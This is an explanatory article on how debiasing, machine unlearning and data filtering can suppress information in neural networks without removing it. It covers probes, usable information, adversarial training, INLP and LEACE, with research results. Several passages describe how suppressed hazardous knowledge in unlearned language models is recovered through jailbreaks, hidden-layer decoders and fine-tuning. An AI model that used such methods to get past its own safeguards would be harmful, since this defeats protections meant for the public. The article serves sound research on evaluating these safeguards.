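# Suppression without removal in debiasing, machine unlearning and training-data filtering

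## What it means to suppress information and what it means to remove it

Developers of neural networks sometimes want a model to lack a particular piece of information. A bank may want a credit model that ignores an applicant's race, and an AI company may want a chatbot that cannot help anyone build a biological weapon. Debiasing, machine unlearning and training-data filtering all serve this purpose, but each can produce a model that passes its developer's tests and still contains the information, or enough material to rebuild it. Suppression makes information harder to use or detect but leaves it in the model, while removal changes the model so that nothing in it depends on the information any longer. The difference matters most when someone has a reason to look for the information, for example a person with a copy of the model and the means to train it further. Two AI safety proposals,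 to build advanced AI without detailed models of people and to build it without hazardous knowledge, also depend on this difference.

### Networks, weights and representations

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, or neurons. Every connection between two neurons has a strength, called its weight, and large language models have billions of weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network on examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce those errors. Nobody programs the features that the network learns to detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an image model whose first layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. Pretraining is a language model's long first phase of training, on huge quantities of text. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that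 already works, usually on much less data and for a narrower purpose.

For each input, every neuron produces a number called its activation. The activations of one layer make up the network's representation of that input at that layer. The representation changes with each input, while the weights, which carry whatever the network has retained from its data, stay fixed once training ends. We can picture a representation as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron in the layer.

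A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. Researchers train small classifiers, known as probes, on another network's representations to find out what information they contain. If a probe can predict the writer's gender from the representation of a sentence, the representation contains information about gender. The simplest probes, called linear probes, multiply each activation by a fixed coefficient, add up the results and compare the sum with a threshold. A linear probe divides the space of representations with one flat boundary, while a classifier with a hidden layer can divide it with curved or broken ones.

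### Where the three techniques intervene

Debiasing changes a network's activations until a classifier can no longer predict a personal attribute, such as race or gender, from them. The developer does this by training the network or by applying a formula to the activations.

Machine unlearning changes the weights of a trained model. The developer trains the model further, or edits it, so that it performs worse on a forget set (examples of what it should lose) but still performs well on a retain set (examples of what it should keep).

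In training-data filtering, the developer deletes or masks the unwanted material before training begins, so no weights adjust to it.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that models do not store facts the way a database does, so a developer cannot locate one training example in the weights and delete it. They use "removal" for training a new model without the data, or for methods that reproduce or approximate that result, and "suppression" for methods that make certain outputs less likely. These definitions classify methods by what the developer does, but do not provide a way to judge the resulting model. The research literature offers three standards for judging it.

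### Three definitions of removal

Deeb and Roger (2024) give the strictest definition of removal in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Their example is the year the World Health Organization was founded, which was 1948. In a hypothetical second world, the founding took place in 1949, the training text gives that year, and everything else is the same. A developer in each world trains a model and then applies the same unlearning procedure. If the procedure removes the fact, the two models' weights should not differ in any predictable way. Random differences do not count, since two training runs on identical data also produce different weights.

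Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal means I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Somebody who considers both years equally likely has one bit of uncertainty. If the mutual information is zero, that person would still have the full bit after studying the unlearned weights with unlimited time and computing power.

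Deeb and Roger limit this definition to facts that are practically impossible to guess from other knowledge. The limit matters because other training data can also depend on the fact. Suppose the data included a 1998 article on the organization's fiftieth anniversary. In the other world the article would date from 1999, so the weights would differ, and the mutual information could stay above zero even if the procedure had erased every direct mention of the founding year. No one can calculate the mutual information for a real model, because that would take many training runs in worlds with different facts. Deeb and Roger estimate it by retraining the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others.

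Debiasing research mostly uses a different standard, which is that an attacker can do no better than chance at recovering the attribute. The attacker is a classifier that a researcher trains after debiasing. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, call an attribute leaked if such a classifier can predict it from the representation with better than chance accuracy, and guarded if nobody can train a classifier that does. Their Twitter data had equal numbers of messages from each group, so chance was 50%.

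"Nobody can train a classifier" covers every possible classifier, but a researcher tries only a few. Later work therefore defines guardedness against a stated kind of attacker. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) define it for any chosen family of classifiers and then study the log-linear family, which turns weighted sums of activations into probabilities. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove that a representation is guarded against linear predictors exactly when every group has the same average representation. Their formula, also called LEACE, makes these averages equal with the smallest possible change to the representation.

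A chance-level probe score can be worthless as evidence that information has been removed. LEACE makes the group averages coincide on the data used to fit it. As He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a linear probe fitted to the same data must then score at chance. It would do so no matter how much the representation revealed about new people or to a nonlinear attacker.

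The third standard is comparison with a model that was never trained on the material. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) define this oracle model as one trained on the original data with everything directly related to the unwanted capability filtered out. An edited model should behave like the oracle, and it should acquire the capability no faster than the oracle when both are fine-tuned on the forget set. Behaviour alone is too weak a criterion, since Lee and colleagues trained a model to reproduce an oracle's outputs almost perfectly and it still relearned much faster than the oracle did.

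Relearning speed is hard to interpret without an oracle. Deeb and Roger note that the number of training steps a model needs to recover lost facts doesn't, by itself, show whether the facts were hidden or deleted. Some methods also aim to make fine-tuning slower, so a slow recovery might reflect only that obstacle. An oracle provides a baseline for comparison, but training one from scratch is expensive for a large model.

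An oracle may still be able to produce the unwanted item. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a model trained without any document that contains a particular phone number. The model may still generate that number from what it has learned about other phone numbers and about numbers in general. This is not a failure of unlearning by the oracle standard, though it may well be one for the phone number's owner.

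A model can therefore meet one standard and fail another. If a filter caught every direct statement of the WHO's founding year but missed the anniversary article, an edited model that matched the resulting oracle in every respect could still have weights that depend on the year. A probe that performs at chance is also weak evidence that the weights no longer contain the information. Deeb and Roger cite RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which disturbs the activations in some of a model's layers whenever the prompt concerns hazardous material. Probes on RMU models don't reach high accuracy, yet people have still extracted the knowledge with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a safeguard.

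For the same reason, a successful attack shows that the information was there, provided that the attacker did not supply it, but a different attack might still recover the information after one has failed. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) applies this in its testing rules, under which a pass supports a claim of removal only for the "evaluated paths, conditions, and times".

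### Usable information

How much information an attacker can extract depends on what the attacker can compute. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure that accounts for this. The paper begins with the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In classical information theory, the messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt them. An analyst with neither the key nor unlimited computation learns almost nothing from them.

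The measure starts from a set V of permitted predictors, for instance all the linear ones. Call the representation X and the attribute Y. A predictor assigns a probability to each possible value of Y, and its loss is the negative logarithm, to base 2, of the probability it gave to the true value. Certainty in the right answer costs 0 bits, an even bet costs 1 bit, and confidence in the wrong answer costs more. Let H_V(Y|∅) be the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach without seeing X, and H_V(Y|X) the lowest it can reach with X. The usable information is the difference:

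I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller V, it can be far lower. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the case that matters most for debiasing: a representation that encodes an attribute in a highly nonlinear form can have high mutual information with it but little information that a linear predictor can use. Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging V never raises the lowest attainable loss. They also show that computation can create usable information, although it cannot create mutual information. Decryption, for example, adds no information to messages in the classical sense, but it lets the analyst use the information they already contain.

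This measure gives suppression a fairly exact meaning. A reader is any procedure that predicts Y from X. A technique suppresses information if it leaves little that a weak reader can use but more that a stronger one can. It removes the information if it leaves nothing for any reader, which is the same as zero mutual information. The idea also applies to a model's weights, though the scale of readers is less formal there. Somebody who types ordinary questions into a model is a weak reader of it, somebody who trains probes on its hidden layers is usually a stronger one, and somebody who can fine-tune it is stronger again. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), another survey, similarly distinguishes "behavioral suppression", which holds against people who can only query the model under standard conditions, from "true forgetting", which holds against everyone, including people with full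 access to the weights. The survey calls true forgetting an open challenge for large language models.

The weak reader can be part of the network itself. A language model ends with a decoder, a linear map that turns the last hidden representation into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities, which stay the same if the same constant is added to every score. So if a fact is encoded along a direction that the decoder maps to an equal shift in all the scores, it has no effect on the output probabilities. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) use this mechanism in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* to prove that, under their assumptions, leakage at the output can be zero while the hidden representation retains any chosen amount of information.

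The theorem shows only that this can happen. To test whether it does, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new decoder on each hidden layer of unlearned models, using 80% of the forget set, and tested the decoders on the other 20%. Across several methods and three benchmarks, the decoders recovered material that was largely absent from the models' own outputs. RMU shows the difference between a weak and a strong reader most clearly. In earlier tests on hazardous biology, it had held up well against linear probes that only had to choose among multiple-choice answers, but it leaked substantially to decoders that generated free text. The study compares the decoders with each model's own output. An oracle would be a better baseline, because a decoder can get somewhat better at plausible guessing by training on the 80%.

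Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, found that even linear probes trained on the layers of unlearned models could still tell which texts had belonged to the forget set, although the usual output measures suggested that unlearning had succeeded. They call this "shallow unlearning". Recognizing that a text was in the forget set is easier than recovering the facts in it, so their result is better evidence that some trace of the text remains than that the model still knows those facts.

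### A worked example

A representation can contain all the information about an attribute even when a reader can extract none of it. For example, suppose a representation consists of two numbers, a and b, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The personal attribute z is their product.

| a | b | Attribute z = a × b | Guess of the rule "+1 only if a + b > 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
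| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 (wrong) |

Neither number alone provides any information about z, because the other is equally likely to preserve its sign or flip it. Together they determine z, so the mutual information between the representation and the attribute is 1 bit, the maximum.

A weak reader, such as a logistic predictor that is linear in a and b, computes a score s = c + ua + vb, with coefficients its designer chooses, and assigns the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)) to z = +1. Its loss is log₂(1 + e^(−s)) when z is +1 and log₂(1 + e^s) when z is −1. The terms ua and vb cancel over the two cases where z is +1, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and also over the two where z is −1, so the average score is c for each value of z. Both loss curves are convex, so the average loss at two different scores is never below the loss at their average, and spreading the scores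 around c cannot lower the average loss. The best predictor therefore has u = v = 0, and the best constant is c = 0, which gives even odds every time and a loss of 1 bit. A predictor without access to a or b would do equally well, so the usable information for the linear reader is zero.

The argument is a special case of the theorem in *LEACE*. Belrose and colleagues prove that if all groups have the same average representation, no linear predictor can beat the best constant one, for any loss that is convex (bends upward in this way). Here both averages are (0, 0). Their formula removes the part of the representation that correlates with the attribute. In this example there is no such part, so applying LEACE would leave a and b unchanged, with a valid guarantee of linear guardedness.

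A reader that multiplies a by b obtains z with certainty, so its loss is zero and its usable information is the full bit. A network with one hidden layer can easily compute this product. Ravfogel and colleagues use the same four-cornered pattern to show that a simpler model is enough. A softmax classifier with four classes can identify which corner a point lies in, and the corner determines z.

The last column of the table raises a further difficulty, because its linear threshold is right in three cases out of four even though linear predictors provably gain nothing from this representation. No linear threshold can do better, since no line separates the two corners where z is +1 from the two where it is −1, but 75% is still well above the 50% expected from a coin toss. The proof concerns loss, which depends on confidence as well as on being right. If the rule uses the score a + b − 1, its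 loss is about 0.45 bits in each of the three cases it gets right and 4.40 bits in the fourth, an average of 1.44. Smaller scores bring the average down towards 1 bit but never below it.

The gap can be wider when a guarantee tolerates a small leak, as practical ones do. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a predictor that always gives the correct answer slightly more than half the probability. At 51%, its loss is 0.97 bits, barely below the 1 bit for an even guess, but its most probable answer is right every time. A developer could truthfully report that the representation leaks less than 0.03 bits while an attacker identifies the attribute of every person in the data. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore define a separate form of guardedness in terms of accuracy, which a developer needs to rule out correct guesses.

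## How debiased representations still reveal personal attributes

Leaving race or gender out of a model's inputs, the simplest way to keep it out of the model's decisions, usually fails because other inputs predict the missing attribute. Elazar and Goldberg give the example of credit scoring from text. Word choice varies with age, race and gender, so a network that scores an applicant's writing can pick up these attributes and use them in the score, even though no input states them. To see how easily this happens, they trained classifiers to predict these attributes from the representations of DeepMoji, a network that other researchers had trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict a suitable emoji for a sentence. The best classifiers predicted the writer's race with 84.7% accuracy, gender with 67.2% and age group with 67.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

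Debiasing therefore modifies the representation, and for several years the most popular method was adversarial training.

### Adversarial debiasing

The method starts with a two-part network. An encoder, h, turns an input x into a representation h(x), and a task classifier, c, predicts the task label y from h(x), for instance whether a tweet is happy or sad. If the representation contained no information about the attribute z, the task classifier could not use z, whatever its weights. To push the encoder towards such a representation, the developer adds an adversary, a third network that trains alongside the other two and learns to predict z from h(x). An attacker differs from an adversary only in that it starts training after the encoder has finished.

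Let L be the loss. At every training step, the adversary's weights change to reduce its own loss:

minimize over adv: L(adv(h(x)), z)

The weights of the encoder and the task classifier change to reduce the task loss and to increase the adversary's loss:

minimize over h and c: L(c(h(x)), y) − L(adv(h(x)), z)

A gradient-reversal layer lets one training procedure improve the adversary and train the encoder against it. Training sends error signals, called gradients, backwards from a network's output to its earliest layers, and each weight changes according to the gradient that reaches it. The gradient-reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes activations forwards unchanged but multiplies the returning gradients by −λ. The adversary improves because it gets ordinary gradients, while the reversed gradients change the encoder to make the adversary worse. A larger λ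 gives the reversed gradients more weight relative to the task.

When training goes well, the adversary's accuracy falls to chance and stays there while the task classifier remains useful. Some earlier work reported only this accuracy as evidence that the attribute was gone.

### What a fresh attacker recovered

Elazar and Goldberg checked this evidence on Twitter messages. One task was to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, which they determined from its emojis before deleting them. The other was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, with the user names deleted. For race, they had 166,000 training tweets and 10,000 test tweets from a collection in which each author's race was estimated from location and wording. For gender and age, they had 160,000 training tweets from 436 users whose details annotators had looked up on LinkedIn. They also balanced the groups within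 each task label.

An encoder was trained with an adversary and then frozen, and an attacker was trained on its representations. The attacker used the same tweets and the same architecture as the adversary, a network with one hidden layer. In the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy at predicting race had fallen to 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, but the attacker's reached 56.0%.

| Task and attribute | Attacker accuracy, no adversary | Attacker accuracy, with adversary | Task accuracy, without and with adversary |
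|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Adversarial training reduced leakage in all four cases but never eliminated it. The reduction was small for gender and age, even though the adversary's accuracy was around 50% for them, as in the other cases.

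The attacker's accuracy for race rose to 59.7% on a further 166,000 tweets that had not been used to train the encoder. That is modest for a single tweet, but an attacker could combine several by the same person. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over 25 tweets would be right about 84% of the time. Real errors are not independent, so the true figure would be lower.

The balanced data also make the method look more effective than it would on much real data, where the attribute often correlates with the task label. For example, few of the CVs labelled "managerial" may belong to women. Elazar and Goldberg imitated this by drawing 80% of the positive tweets from one racial group and 80% of the negative tweets from the other. They kept the attacker's data balanced so that it could not score well merely by predicting sentiment. The attacker's accuracy was 73.5% without an adversary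 and 60.6% with one. However, the race labels came partly from the wording of the tweets, so these texts probably reveal race more readily than most writing does.

Elazar and Goldberg tested whether the encoder had removed the attribute from its training tweets but failed to generalize to new ones. They trained attackers on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the remaining 10%. The attackers scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the attribute could still be detected even in the representations of tweets that the adversary had trained on.

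They then tried to strengthen the adversary. Enlarging its hidden layer from 300 units to up to 8,000 helped with gender and age but not with race in the sentiment task. Raising λ gave similarly mixed results, and at λ = 5 the sentiment classifier never exceeded 50% accuracy. The most consistent improvement came from training several adversaries at once from different starting weights. With five, the attacker's accuracy for race fell from 56.0% to 54.8%. With ten, the network could not learn the main task. On the unbalanced data, larger adversaries made the leak worse. Even with five adversaries, the attacker's accuracy was 58.6%, and task accuracy fell to 71.5%, from 79.5% without an adversary.

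Elazar and Goldberg ran two further experiments to find where in the encoder the information survived. The encoder had an embedding matrix, which holds one vector for each word, and a recurrent network, which reads these vectors in order. They combined parts of a leaky encoder, trained without an adversary, with parts of a guarded one, trained with five. The attacker reached 67.8% accuracy with the leaky recurrent network and guarded word vectors, but only 59.3% with the guarded network and leaky vectors. Most of the leak therefore came from the way the network combined words.

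The word vectors also contributed to the leakage, and rare words may explain part of their contribution. The team repeated the adversarial training ten times, trained an attacker on each result, and selected the tweets whose race label at least nine of the ten attackers predicted correctly. These tweets contained significantly rarer words than tweets on which the attackers split evenly. A rare word appears in few training examples, so the adversary has few chances to influence its vector.

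### Why a failing adversary is weak evidence

The adversary's accuracy measures how well one classifier predicts the attribute at one point in training, but leakage depends on the best classifier anyone could train on the finished representation. That classifier is at least as good as the adversary, so the adversary's accuracy is only a lower bound on leakage.

Adversarial training also tends to widen the gap between the adversary's accuracy and that of an attacker trained afterwards. The encoder gets gradients only from the adversary's current weights. If the first activation is positive for one group and negative for the other, and the adversary has learned to use it, the encoder can raise the adversary's loss by reversing the sign or by moving the same information to an activation the adversary gives little weight. The adversary needs many steps to catch up, and by then the encoder has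 changed again. The adversary's accuracy can therefore stay around 50% even though the attribute is easy to read throughout. An attacker trains on an encoder that no longer changes, so it can do better without being larger or more sophisticated. Elazar and Goldberg call the gap surprising and do not establish its cause, but this account fits their finding that several adversaries worked better than one, since a change that defeats one adversary is less likely to defeat several at once.

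Zhao and Gordon (2019) note in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that an adversary with limited capacity can enforce only approximate independence between the representation and the attribute, even if training fully converges.

Adversarial training can leave a representation more revealing than it would be without protection. Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, trained encoders that compress photographs of faces for transmission, with smile recognition as the task and gender as the attribute to protect. A later attacker identified gender 56.9% of the time from an unprotected encoder and 70.6% of the time from one trained with a gradient-reversal layer.

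### Deleting directions

Other methods edit the representation with a formula instead of using adversarial training. They grew out of work on word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed measuring a word's gender bias by its projection onto a "gender direction", roughly the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". Their debiasing method sets this projection to zero for every word that is not gendered by definition, so that a word such as "nurse" lies no closer to "she" than to "he".

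In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether debiased word vectors still reveal gender bias. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original vectors, excluding words like "mother", and had an algorithm sort the debiased vectors into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original bias with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. Accuracy was 85.6% for embeddings that another team had trained to confine gender to a single removable coordinate. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the gender of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy for the debiased vectors and 96.5% for the other team's embeddings.

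Debiased word embeddings still reveal gender because deleting one direction barely changes the distances between ordinary words. "Nurse" has moved away from "she", but it is still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which have moved with it. Gonen and Goldberg worry most about this kind of association, because a CV classifier can learn to prefer one cluster of words without using explicitly gendered terms. Their tests used the most strongly biased words, so the accuracies would be lower for vocabulary in general.

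If one direction isn't enough, a developer can keep deleting. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, in *Null It Out*. It repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the representations. Call its vector of coefficients w.
2. Multiply every representation by P = I − wwᵀ/(wᵀw), where I is the identity matrix. This deletes the component along w, so the classifier now gives every input the same score.
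3. Train a new linear classifier on the projected data, and stop when none does better than guessing.

On word embeddings, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten directions learned from data reduced it to 54.4%, while removing ten that people had chosen, from pairs such as "mother" and "father", reduced it only to 80.7%. But after all 35 rounds, a network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. The kind of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used fell to chance on the same vectors, so a developer who repeated only their test would have wrongly concluded that nonlinear classifiers could not recover gender.

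Linear protection also turned out to need fewer than thirty-five rounds. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports about as much linear protection from one projection along the difference between the groups' averages, with less disturbance to the rest of the space. Most effects of the extra INLP rounds appeared after linear protection had already been achieved. A long run also doesn't prove that a network spreads the attribute over many directions. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case where deleting one direction always suffices, yet a reversible remixing of the activations raises the number of rounds from one to two.

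### The LEACE formula

LEACE gets the linear guarantee in one step. Equal group averages, the condition for linear guardedness, amount to a zero cross-covariance between the representation X and the attribute Z, as *LEACE* proves. Write Zⱼ for an indicator that is 1 for people in group j and 0 for everyone else. The covariance of the i-th activation with this indicator is

Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(Zⱼ = 1) · (E[Xᵢ | Zⱼ = 1] − E[Xᵢ])

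where E stands for the average. Every group has a positive probability, so the covariance is zero exactly when the group's average activation equals the overall average. The cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ collects these numbers for all activations and groups.

Multiplying the representations by a matrix P changes the cross-covariance to PΣ_XZ. So a linear edit guards the attribute exactly when P sends every column of Σ_XZ to zero. Many matrices do this, including the one that turns every representation into zeros. LEACE is the edit with the smallest average squared change:

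r(x) = x − W⁺ P_WΣ W (x − E[X])

The formula is read from right to left. First it subtracts the average representation from x. The whitening matrix W then rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. The orthogonal projection P_WΣ onto the column space of WΣ_XZ keeps only the part that covaries with the attribute. Finally, the pseudoinverse W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from x.

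The rescaling lets LEACE guard an attribute while changing the activations less than deletion would. Suppose two activations each have average 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.5, and only the first covaries with the attribute. Deleting the first activation would guard the attribute with an average squared change of 1. LEACE instead replaces it with half of the second activation, which is the best linear estimate of the first from the second. This guards the attribute equally well, but the average squared change is only 0.75 because LEACE keeps the part of the first activation that can be linearly predicted from the second.

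Belrose and colleagues used both INLP and LEACE to erase part-of-speech information from BERT, a language model. INLP removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, yet a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. On a collection of short biographies, erasing gender with LEACE lowered occupation-prediction accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

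### What linear guardedness leaves open

The guarantee covers only linear models that are applied to the data used to fit the formula and given no other information about the person. Each of these conditions can fail in practice.

He and colleagues measured the first two on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. They used four image networks and 85 pairs of facial attributes, treating one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as sensitive. They report the AUROC, the probability that an attacker ranks a random person who has the attribute above a random person who lacks it, so 0.5 is chance. After LEACE, a linear attacker scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit it, as LEACE guarantees. On new people, linear attackers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the network, because averages that coincide in one sample differ slightly in another. Attackers with a hidden layer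 averaged between 0.863 and 0.903 on new people. Fitting LEACE to more data reduces the sampling error but not the nonlinear leak.

After an attribute is erased linearly at one layer, the network's later layers, which are nonlinear, can compute it again in a form that a linear classifier can read, much as a hidden layer can multiply the two numbers in the earlier example. *LEACE* addresses this with "concept scrubbing", which applies the formula at every layer in order and fits each edit to activations that the earlier edits have changed. This prevents a linear classifier from reading the attribute at any layer, at least on the fitting data, but each layer can still pass on nonlinear traces.

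Extra knowledge on the attacker's side causes a different kind of leak. Ravfogel and colleagues already pointed out in 2020 that a data set may guard gender as a whole while a classifier can still recover it among nurses alone. He and colleagues prove that something like this is unavoidable for linear erasure whenever the task and the attribute are associated. Let W be the task label, now with the values 0 and 1, and q the share of people with W = 1. Let m₀ and m₁ be the average representations for the two labels, ρ₀ and ρ₁ the share of people with the attribute under each, and c₀ and c₁ the covariance between representation and attribute among people with the same label. The overall covariance is a sum of within-label and between-label parts, and erasure forces the sum to zero:

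(1 − q)c₀ + q·c₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(m₁ − m₀) = 0

If the attribute is more common under one label, ρ₁ − ρ₀ is not zero. If the representation is still linearly useful for the task, m₁ − m₀ is not zero either. The first two terms must then cancel the last, so c₀ and c₁ cannot both be zero. An attacker who knows the label can use whichever is nonzero to help infer the attribute.

A medical example shows how easily an audit can miss this. A hospital might share representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect collapsed lungs. Some X-rays also show a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has had treatment. In a collection of 19,237 X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, 88% of the images with a tube also showed a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without. Predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone therefore gives an AUROC of 0.886. After LEACE, an attacker with only the representation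 reached 0.804, which looks safe because it is lower than the diagnosis alone gives. But among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker still reached 0.771, so the representations disclosed treatment history that the diagnosis didn't.

The guarantee may also fail if the encoder keeps training after the developer has fitted the formula. The formula deletes only the directions that revealed the attribute when it was fitted. If the attribute helps with the task, further training can cause the encoder to represent it along other directions, which the old formula does not delete. Eid and colleagues therefore refit LEACE every five passes through the data, separately for each task label. In their face experiment, this kept smile recognition at 86.3%, compared with 60.7% when they applied LEACE once at the end.

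Their results provide less evidence about whether encoders reroute information in this way. Switching off every privacy component, including LEACE, left the nonlinear attacker's accuracy for gender at 55.3%, the same as for the full system. They also note that an attacker who sees only the smile label would score 58.0%, and interpret lower scores as a sign that the representation adds nothing beyond the label. The X-ray example shows why that inference is unsafe. Rerouting remains a plausible risk, and *LEACE* also raises it as an open question about training networks under such constraints.

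### Erasers for nonlinear readers

To stop nonlinear readers, the groups' representations must have the same distribution, including the same spread and correlations, not just the same average. Researchers have tried several ways to achieve this, but none has a guarantee like LEACE's.

*Shielded Representations* (2023) extends the INLP loop. In each round, it trains a neural network as the classifier and moves each representation along the network's gradient until the network can no longer tell the groups apart. Another approach uses a function called a kernel to map representations into a richer space and applies linear erasure there, but *LEACE* reports that erasers fitted with one kernel do not protect well against attackers that use another. The methods FaRM and KRaM train a multilayer network to spread out the representations within each group until the groups become hard to distinguish.

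Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) compare FaRM and KRaM with a method of their own, LEOPARD, in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*. LEOPARD searches for a projection that keeps r dimensions of the representation and makes the groups' distributions as similar as possible. It measures the difference with a statistic that, given unlimited data, is zero only if the distributions are identical. The "cascaded" version applies LEACE first and then searches in what is left. They tested all the methods with new nonlinear attackers. These are the results for gender in the biographies, where always guessing the larger group gives 53.5% for gender and 33.5% for occupation:

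| Representation | Attacker accuracy on gender | Accuracy on occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |

These methods bring nonlinear attackers much closer to chance than LEACE could, but they can greatly reduce accuracy on the main task. With LEOPARD, lowering the attacker's accuracy on gender from 55.9% to 54.1% reduced occupation accuracy by another 11 points. The loss was smaller for race in the Twitter data, where FaRM and KRaM both cut the attacker's accuracy from 88.0% to 53.7% while sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 73.9%. Race and sentiment are unrelated in that data set by design, whereas occupation and gender are related. The Twitter encoder had also been tuned for sentiment, which may have helped.

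*LEACE* conjectures that nobody can hide an attribute from every nonlinear classifier without ruining the representation, unless they know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and an erasure method would have to find information that no practical classifier can detect.

### What erasure costs

Some of the loss of usefulness comes from imperfect methods, and some of it no method can avoid. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, a 2025 paper, calculates the unavoidable part when the attribute has to disappear completely. Let R be the cleaned representation, computed from X alone. If R has zero mutual information with the attribute Z, then

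I(R; X) = I(R; X | Z) ≤ H(X | Z)

where H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about the original representation that remains for someone who knows the attribute. If the original contains 10 bits of information and 1 of them concerns gender, a perfect eraser can keep at most 9. Keeping more means leaking: every bit above the limit brings at least one bit about the attribute with it.

Practical methods lose much more information than this limit, because the paper's theory assumes a finite set of possible representations that never overlap between groups. The limit also counts all bits equally. If the one bit about gender was also the best predictor of the task, losing it makes the representation much less useful for that task.

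Zhao and Gordon put a number on that expense for yes-or-no tasks. Perfect removal implies that any classifier using the representation must give positive predictions at the same rate in both groups, a condition called demographic parity. Let b₀ and b₁ be the true rates of positive cases in the two groups, and e₀ and e₁ the classifier's error rates. They prove that

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |b₀ − b₁|

If a classifier predicts yes for a share p of a group whose true share is b, it must be wrong about at least |p − b| of the group. Parity makes p the same for both groups, so if their true shares are b₀ and b₁, their error rates must add up to at least |b₀ − b₁|. This bound holds for every encoder and every classifier, however much data they learn from. When the true shares are equal, the bound is zero.

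An experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues illustrates the bound. They applied INLP to sentiment prediction on tweets from two equally large racial groups and varied how strongly race correlated with sentiment. With no correlation, INLP lowered accuracy from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets came from one group and 80% of the sad ones from the other, it lowered accuracy from 84% to 67%. In the second case, the true shares of happy tweets in the two groups are 0.8 and 0.2, so under parity the groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.6, and accuracy cannot exceed 70%. The original classifier, at 84%, must therefore have violated parity. After INLP, the classifier still treated the groups differently, though the gap between them in how often it recognized a tweet's true sentiment fell from 0.45 to 0.15.

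"Accuracy" here means agreement with the recorded labels. If those labels reflect past discrimination, as hiring records might, part of the lost accuracy is the ability to reproduce that discrimination, which a developer may be glad to lose. In medicine, developers usually want to predict the labels accurately. For the chest X-rays, He and colleagues found that LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUROC for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, since much of what predicts a collapsed lung also predicts a tube. A nonlinear classifier's AUROC fell by only 0.021. LEACE had made the connection unavailable to linear classifiers without removing it, so honest users with simple models lost the most performance, while an attacker with a nonlinear classifier could still detect the tube.

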